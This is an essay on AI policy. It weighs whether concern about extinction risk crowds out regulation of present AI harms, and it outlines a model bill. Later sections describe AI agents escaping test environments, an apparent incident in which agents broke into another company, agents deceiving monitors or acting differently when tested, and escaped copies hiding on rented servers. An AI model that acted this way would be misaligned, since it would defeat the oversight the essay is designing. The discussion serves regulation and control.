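Elon Musk has warned about extinction for years, and his company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. Musk's fears may be sincere, but a company can still profit from a debate that is mostly about the future.

### What headlines do to public concern

The claim about the public has the best evidence. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

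Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential threats, present harms or the benefits of AI, or, in the control group, no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

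The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
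|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the 0.42-point fall in May fits the distraction argument, and it is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated more statements, so it may well have been chance. In June, people in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

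The experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Participants could rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a committee has to divide its hearing time between them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from three years of news coverage. Still, politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to keep working on problems that voters care about, so the results suggest that neglect of present harms is somewhat less likely.

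### Laws, money and staff

AI laws became much more common in American states after 2023, whereas we would expect laws on present harms to have become rarer if work on extinction risk were using up legislators' time. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. By the middle of 2025, 38 states had adopted about 100 more, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. None of these was a frontier safety law like California's SB 53, and only three states have passed one since.

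Such totals are a crude measure, because a short law against sexual deepfakes counts as much as SB 53. They also can't show how many laws states would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. But California shows that a legislature can address both catastrophic risks and present harms. Within about two weeks of signing SB 53 in 2025, Newsom signed laws on companion chatbots, deepfake pornography and AI systems that pose as doctors. He vetoed a bill on automated management of workers because he thought it was too broad. Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, but no frontier safety law.

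Europe offers better evidence for the distraction argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, while keeping the rules for the most capable models on schedule. This is what crowding out would look like, but the Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were late, and companies had complained about the cost. Colorado replaced its discrimination law after pressure from companies and the Trump administration, which wanted less regulation in general.

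Data on funding is less complete. Large charitable funders kept supporting work on present harms after extinction became prominent. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms.

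Government spending is stronger evidence that attention to extinction crowds out present harms. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The next year it offered a total of £10 million to existing regulators, such as those for privacy and medicines, to prepare for AI. In 2025 ministers said the institute would not focus on bias, though they gave it a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. Present harms clearly got less money, but nobody knows whether the £100 million would otherwise have gone to privacy or equality regulators. An engineer who tests whether models can help someone make bioweapons also can't easily do the work of a discrimination lawyer.

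### Britain in autumn 2026

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who on September 8 introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Six days later the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

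Concern about extinction clearly did not stop Sobel from working on present harms. The human rights inquiry held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, while his speech introducing the superintelligence bill took up to ten minutes. But he is one backbencher, and the government largely decides what Parliament has time to pass.

The committee wanted an AI bill and a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it called for bans on some uses and prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. It also complained that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, a gap that matters just as much for extinction risk. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

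The government rejected Sobel's bill within days, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who says Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer that copies books without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

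The government's response to the human rights report was due by November 14, but ministers had not published one as of November 17.

Narrower measures did better on both sides. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports planned changes to legislation and new incident-response arrangements.

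On October 19 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

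Ministers had drafted a new security power five weeks after the human rights report came out, but after nine weeks they still had not answered the report. This may mean they give security priority over rights. It isn't good evidence that attention to extinction crowded out rights, because cyberattacks are a present harm too, and AI agents had already attacked government systems abroad.

Economic worries explain more. The committee said the government's approach had focused on growth. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That fear would apply to a strong human rights law as much as to a ban on superintelligence. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons business committee argued almost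 the opposite, that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It asked for both frontier safety duties and digital rights.

### Trading state laws for a federal one

The clearest way attention to extinction could crowd out present harms is through a bargain in Congress. Companies would accept a federal law on catastrophic risk, and in return Congress would override state AI laws, including those on present harms. People worried about extinction would get a national rule, and companies would no longer face different rules in different states. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system might lose a legal protection without gaining anything from the bargain.

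Congress could move in this direction once Democrats take control in January 2027, because many of them want safety rules and President Trump, who could veto those rules, wants pre-emption. The harm to the job applicant would depend on how broadly Congress worded the bill. The table compares the main proposals so far, using an Illinois law against discrimination by AI in employment and California's law on companion chatbots as examples of laws on present harms.

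| Proposal | State frontier safety laws | Illinois employment law | California chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version, 2025 | Blocked | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Probably survives | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Largely displaced | Survives | Survives |

As written, the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of these bills, is therefore not the bargain that critics fear, but negotiators could widen its pre-emption clause late in the process to win votes. A wider clause would threaten some laws on present harms more than others. Trump's executive order of December 2025 excluded child safety laws from the pre-emption it asked officials to propose, but it criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name.

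The moratorium proposed in 2025 shows that people with the two concerns can also help each other. It would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either took effect, without putting a federal safety law in their place, and groups worried about extinction opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter version, then abandoned it because she said it did not do enough to protect children and artists. Senate support for the moratorium then collapsed, so worries about present harms helped save the frontier safety laws.

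Those groups should refuse any bargain that displaces laws on discrimination or chatbots, even in exchange for a good law on frontier AI. A federal law on catastrophic risk can work without displacing those laws. If the groups agreed to such a bargain, they would also prove the distraction argument right and lose allies they may need in the next vote.

### Whether present harms crowd out extinction

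Richards and colleagues say that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If time and attention are limited, though, giving priority to known harms would probably also make it harder to deal with existential risk. State legislatures have passed far more laws on present harms than on catastrophic risk. That alone doesn't prove that one displaced the other, but Britain is a likely example of such displacement.

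Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have required those companies to hand over models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year to prepare a larger one that would also cover copyright, after a long dispute with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train AI. By early December 2026 the government had introduced neither bill.

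Copyright and ministers' worries about driving AI companies away both contributed to the delay in testing models. But musicians and writers could show Parliament what they stood to lose, while nobody could identify a victim of the delay.

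## Ways to build long-term protection into near-term law

Some laws could both help people whom AI harms today and reduce the risk of extinction. Researchers have suggested several ways to write such laws, though they have mostly not drafted bills. Legislators have plenty of opportunities to try these approaches. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They complain that the media describe all of these as "AI legislation", whether the subject is deepfakes or rogue AI.

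### Four questions behind two labels

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to treat "near-term" problems such as biased algorithms as unconnected with the "long-term" risks of superhuman AI, as people often do. In a passage that Price quotes, they point out that technology "can exhibit strong path dependence", so today's decisions can limit later choices. For example, if a government hands its benefits system to AI and lets its experienced staff go, a later government will find it hard to switch the AI off.

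Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the two labels mix up four questions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from present AI or from much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: do the effects matter now or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

A government could use today's face recognition to track its opponents, and the effects might last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect cases like this because they don't fit the label "near-term" or "long-term".

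The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

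A legislator can use the four questions to write a clearer bill. A court would struggle to apply a duty to reduce "long-term AI risk", but an engineer can test whether a system can copy itself to another computer. The questions don't settle whether someone with $100 million should spend it on preventing a limited harm that is certain or an uncertain one that could kill everyone.

### Agreement without shared reasons

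Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two camps leave such disagreements unresolved and cooperate anyway. They borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Religious and secular governments reached one in 1948, when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where human rights come from.

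Stix and Maas think this approach suits urgent problems involving disagreements that are unlikely to be settled soon. They propose starting with military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, and tools that let governments or companies control what people see and do. A civil liberties lawyer might support limits on surveillance to protect protesters this year, while someone who worries about existential risk might support the same limits to stop a regime from making its rule permanent.

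Stix and Maas support their proposal with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Three or four cases can't show that unity caused the success, but common sense supports the proposal equally well.

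Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement like this can break down when circumstances change, because the parties never agreed on the reasons for it. It can also cut short a discussion that might have led to a better policy. The worst result would be an agreement on something vague like "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want the parties to agree on specific measures, such as certifying products that pass named safety tests.

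The alliance against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is a good example of what they had in mind. But agreement is often not enough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that people on both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no concrete federal action on any of these.

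### Present harms that add up

A stronger claim is that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

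Her main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers have broken into countless household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe their governments, and countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

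Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already argued, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that present AI could be a risk factor because rivalry over it discourages countries from cooperating and encourages developers to neglect safety. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as a war between great powers might. Their claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to accept, since AI only has to make some other danger a little worse.

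Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is far more interconnected now, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example is awkward because those economies also recovered. She also argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock she describes is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be catastrophic for any society. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to measure how harms combine and to tell when they are approaching a dangerous level.

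Kasirzadeh wants regulators in each sector to watch for AI problems and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system, and a central body to oversee the most advanced AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises laws that assume regulators can list AI's harms and deal with each one separately. Legislators could extend the state frontier laws to cover "a series of related incidents" as well as a single incident. The laws would then apply to a hundred linked attacks on hospitals that each killed one person.

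Legislators shouldn't make help for victims depend on this theory. A disabled man who loses his home care because of a software error deserves a remedy whether or not the error brings civilization closer to collapse. If legislators ranked present harms by how much they add to extinction risk, they would probably ignore most of them.

### Regulating the system as well as its uses

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want law to address AI "not only in its particular applications, but as a technology". This matters because one model can have thousands of uses. If a hospital used a model to schedule nurses, hospital regulators could check that it did so fairly, but they would have no reason to check whether the same model could break into a bank's computer systems.

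The article calls for oversight before harm occurs, backed by legislation and lawsuits, and argues that past treaties show countries can cooperate on new technology. Such oversight would require a legislature to make an official responsible for the model itself as well as for each use. The EU's AI Act already covers both, with one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

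Rules for models can't replace rules for uses. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the software that makes high-stakes predictions about people mostly relies on simple statistics and a few variables, with almost no use of modern AI methods. A law that covered only advanced models would therefore miss the serious harm a benefits office could do with a formula simple enough to run on a phone.

Putting rules on near-term harms and long-term risks in one statute doesn't guarantee them equal treatment, as the proposed delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules shows. A combined law needs separate starting dates and separate funding for each part.

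### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see AI as a transformative technology but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it changes society. For example, even if AI designs new drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They criticise AI company leaders for ignoring such obstacles, and others for wanting to preserve existing institutions at all costs. They want alignment to be one of many defences and resilience to "become central". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar proposal, with measures to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of AI.

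In their essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws with AI, pay experts who report flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some software already finds flaws faster than any person could, and they describe how it became a standard defensive tool even though attackers could download it too. They also explain that governments neglect this kind of work because it requires money from the legislature and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

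A legislator can act on this without deciding how likely extinction is. The case is strongest for critical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. But the comparison with older security tools is limited, because those tools never chose a target themselves, and OpenAI's agents went on to break into another company. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can keep up in biology, because some weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

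### What each instrument does

Six instruments come up repeatedly in these proposals and in existing laws. They don't help both groups equally.

| Instrument | For a person harmed today | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Can show that the same error hurt many other people | Warns of escapes and deception, provided the duty applies before anyone gets hurt |
| Audits | Can find systems that wrongly reject people | Can check containment and shutdown, but can't prove that the next model is safe |
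| Whistleblower protection | Lets a caseworker or engineer reveal a known fault | May be the only way outsiders learn about a model that a company uses internally |
| Regulators' technical staff | Can reproduce a wrong decision and challenge the supplier's explanation | Can run their own tests and read an agent's logs |
| Duties triggered by a measured capability | Do little, since very simple systems can cause the harm | Require precautions before release, if the test detects the ability |
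| Review clauses | Can extend the law to new harms | Can keep tests and thresholds current, but may be too slow for a sudden jump in ability |

Audits have to examine how systems perform in use. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it internally. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An auditor checking how well a company contains its AI agents could be similarly misled by relying on the company's own tests.

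Technical staff are probably the most valuable of the six, because a regulator without them has to take the company's word for everything else. But one team can't easily handle both welfare software, which requires knowledge of benefits law, and an escaped agent, which requires knowledge of computer security.

### Duties triggered by a measured capability

Besides the problem of choosing a test, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points to a timing problem. Developers need to know whether a duty applies before they have to comply with it, and they might need to know before training has produced anything to test.

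A law can avoid this problem by using two triggers. A company's research spending, which it knows in advance, would determine whether it has to test its agents. The test result would then determine what else it has to do. An agent that never broke out of a test environment might need only ordinary security. One that broke out by using publicly known flaws might need stronger isolation and an outside monitor. One that discovered new flaws and used them to escape would have to stay in a sealed facility until the regulator had reviewed it.

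The law also has to specify how much testing is enough. If an agent breaks out once in every 100 attempts, a test with 20 attempts will miss this 82% of the time. A tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-out. An agent that breaks out once in 1,000 attempts will still pass a 300-attempt test about three times in four. A company that runs this agent 10,000 times a day in the same conditions can expect ten break-outs daily. These figures also assume that an agent behaves no differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Passing a test should therefore never exempt a company from monitoring its agents.

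Tests for AI systems go out of date, so an agency needs the power to change them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against this kind of law, arguing that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it", partly because industries capture their regulators. Companies would certainly try to influence the tests. Lawmakers can reasonably let courts work out how old, general rules about fair procedure apply to a wrongful benefits decision, but they can't wait for courts to learn from a loss of control over AI that might be permanent.

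### A short bill

The outline below is for Congress, though a state could pass most of it. The sums and time limits are only illustrations.

1. Part 1 covers any automated system that decides, or helps to decide, whether someone gets benefits, work, housing, credit or health care, however simple the system is. The organisation using it must tell the person, give the actual reasons and offer a review by someone with power to change the decision. Existing benefits continue until the review ends.
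2. Part 2 covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, and others that the regulator designates. They must test models during training and before using them internally, monitor their agents, and take the precautions that the results call for.
3. Both parts use one website for incident reports. An organisation has 15 days to report an error that affects more than 50 people. A developer has 24 hours to report that an agent has escaped, entered another system without permission or deceived its monitors, even if it did no damage.
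4. Organisations covered by either part pay for audits through a levy, but the regulator chooses the auditors. Employees and contractors can report problems directly to the regulator and can sue if their employer punishes them.
5. The regulator can suspend a decision system that keeps making the same error. It can also suspend work on a frontier model for 45 days if the model poses an imminent danger, and can order hosting companies to shut down escaped copies. Anyone subject to an order gets a hearing within a week.
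6. A Decisions Division enforces Part 1 and a Frontier Division enforces Part 2. Each has its own director, investigators, technical staff and budget of at least $50 million a year, and neither can use the other's money or staff.
7. States may pass stricter laws on either subject.
8. The Frontier Division updates its tests at least once a year. Every three years, an outside panel publishes a review of both parts and recommends changes to Congress.

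The right to keep benefits during a review builds on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could stop welfare payments. The suspension power resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act. Separate budgets are a barrier because federal agencies generally can't move money between appropriations without Congress's permission, but Congress could still cut one division's budget the following year.

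#### A benefits decision

Suppose a state's software cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 22 because it misreads a code on a new form. Under Part 1, the state has to send her the reason, so she can see that the software has her condition wrong. She asks for a review and keeps her 40 hours in the meantime. A caseworker corrects the mistake.

The same error affects 800 other people. If only one in ten asks for a review, 720 of them will keep receiving too little care. The state has to report the error, and the Decisions Division can suspend the software, but the outline doesn't require the state to reopen the cases of people who never complained. The drafters should add that duty, along with back payments for anyone who lost money. Part 2 doesn't help the woman, so her protection can't depend on the Frontier Division having staff to spare.

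#### An escaped agent

If an agent found an unknown flaw during a security test, reached the internet and broke into another company, much as OpenAI's agents did in July, the bill would require the developer to report the escape. This would apply even if the escape hurt nobody, and however little computation the model took to train. Investigators would then read the logs, repeat the capability tests and decide whether to suspend work on the model. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the July incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which adds that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

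The 24 hours should start when a competent monitoring system would have raised the alarm. If they start only when a company discovers an escape, a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Sanders and Casar say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape.

If the agent had copied itself to rented servers, the Frontier Division could order American hosting companies to shut them down. It would need help from other governments to reach servers abroad. If the agent was good enough at hiding, the order might not name the right servers.

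### Where the aims conflict

**Open models.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, a university can test the model for bias without asking permission, and a small agency can use it without sending people's records to a large company. But the developer can't take the weights back, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Barnett and Scher expect openly releasing very capable models to greatly increase the danger from terrorists.

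Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They fear that enforcing restrictions would lead to the government controlling what researchers can publish. Still, a few months could be enough to fix many security flaws. A reasonable law would let developers publish a model unless it had failed a specific test for a severe danger, and would give independent researchers access to the models that failed. Such a law would still sometimes deny the public a useful model because of a harm that might never happen.

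Market concentration raises a similar problem. A regulator can inspect five developers much more easily than 500. Barnett and Scher count central control over safeguards as an advantage of a single national AI project, but they also rate its risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Powerful companies are also harder to regulate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that relied on one company to run its benefits system would find it hard to punish that company.

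The two aims also require different rules on secrecy. A person who loses benefits needs to know how the software reached its decision, so the bill should require full disclosure to that person, even if the supplier calls the information a trade secret. A report on an escaped agent might describe a security flaw that criminals could use the same day, so the bill should allow a short delay before publication. It should also fix the publication date, because otherwise companies will describe embarrassing mistakes as security matters.

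### Where shared measures are too weak

Measures that both camps support tend to be mild. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues criticize laws on present harms for being too mild. They argue that transparency doesn't produce accountability on its own and that even an unbiased system can threaten vulnerable people. They want lawmakers to draw firm lines. On this view, the disabled woman might be better off if the state couldn't use software to set her hours at all.

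Barnett and Scher are much harsher about light regulation of frontier AI, calling it "extremely unsafe". Most of the bill relies on learning from failures, which would be impossible after extinction. Only its pre-release precautions and suspension power might prevent extinction. Both depend on officials recognising the danger in time, and neither applies to developers in other countries.

Barnett and Scher propose building an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. They think this should be uncontroversial, because people can support the ability to stop without agreeing that it is time to stop. It would also be useful against terrorism. This is close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe, but legislatures would have to do much more than they would for incident reporting, because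 governments would need to track specialised chips and monitor data centres across borders.

In an emergency, officials might have to shut down a model that hospitals, power companies and benefits offices already use, as well as halt the development of new ones. They would hesitate to give that order if people would die or lose their benefits as a result. AI legislation should therefore require providers of essential services to show every year that they can operate for a week without AI. Disabled people who rely on these services would then still get their care during an ordinary software failure, or if officials had to shut down a dangerous model.
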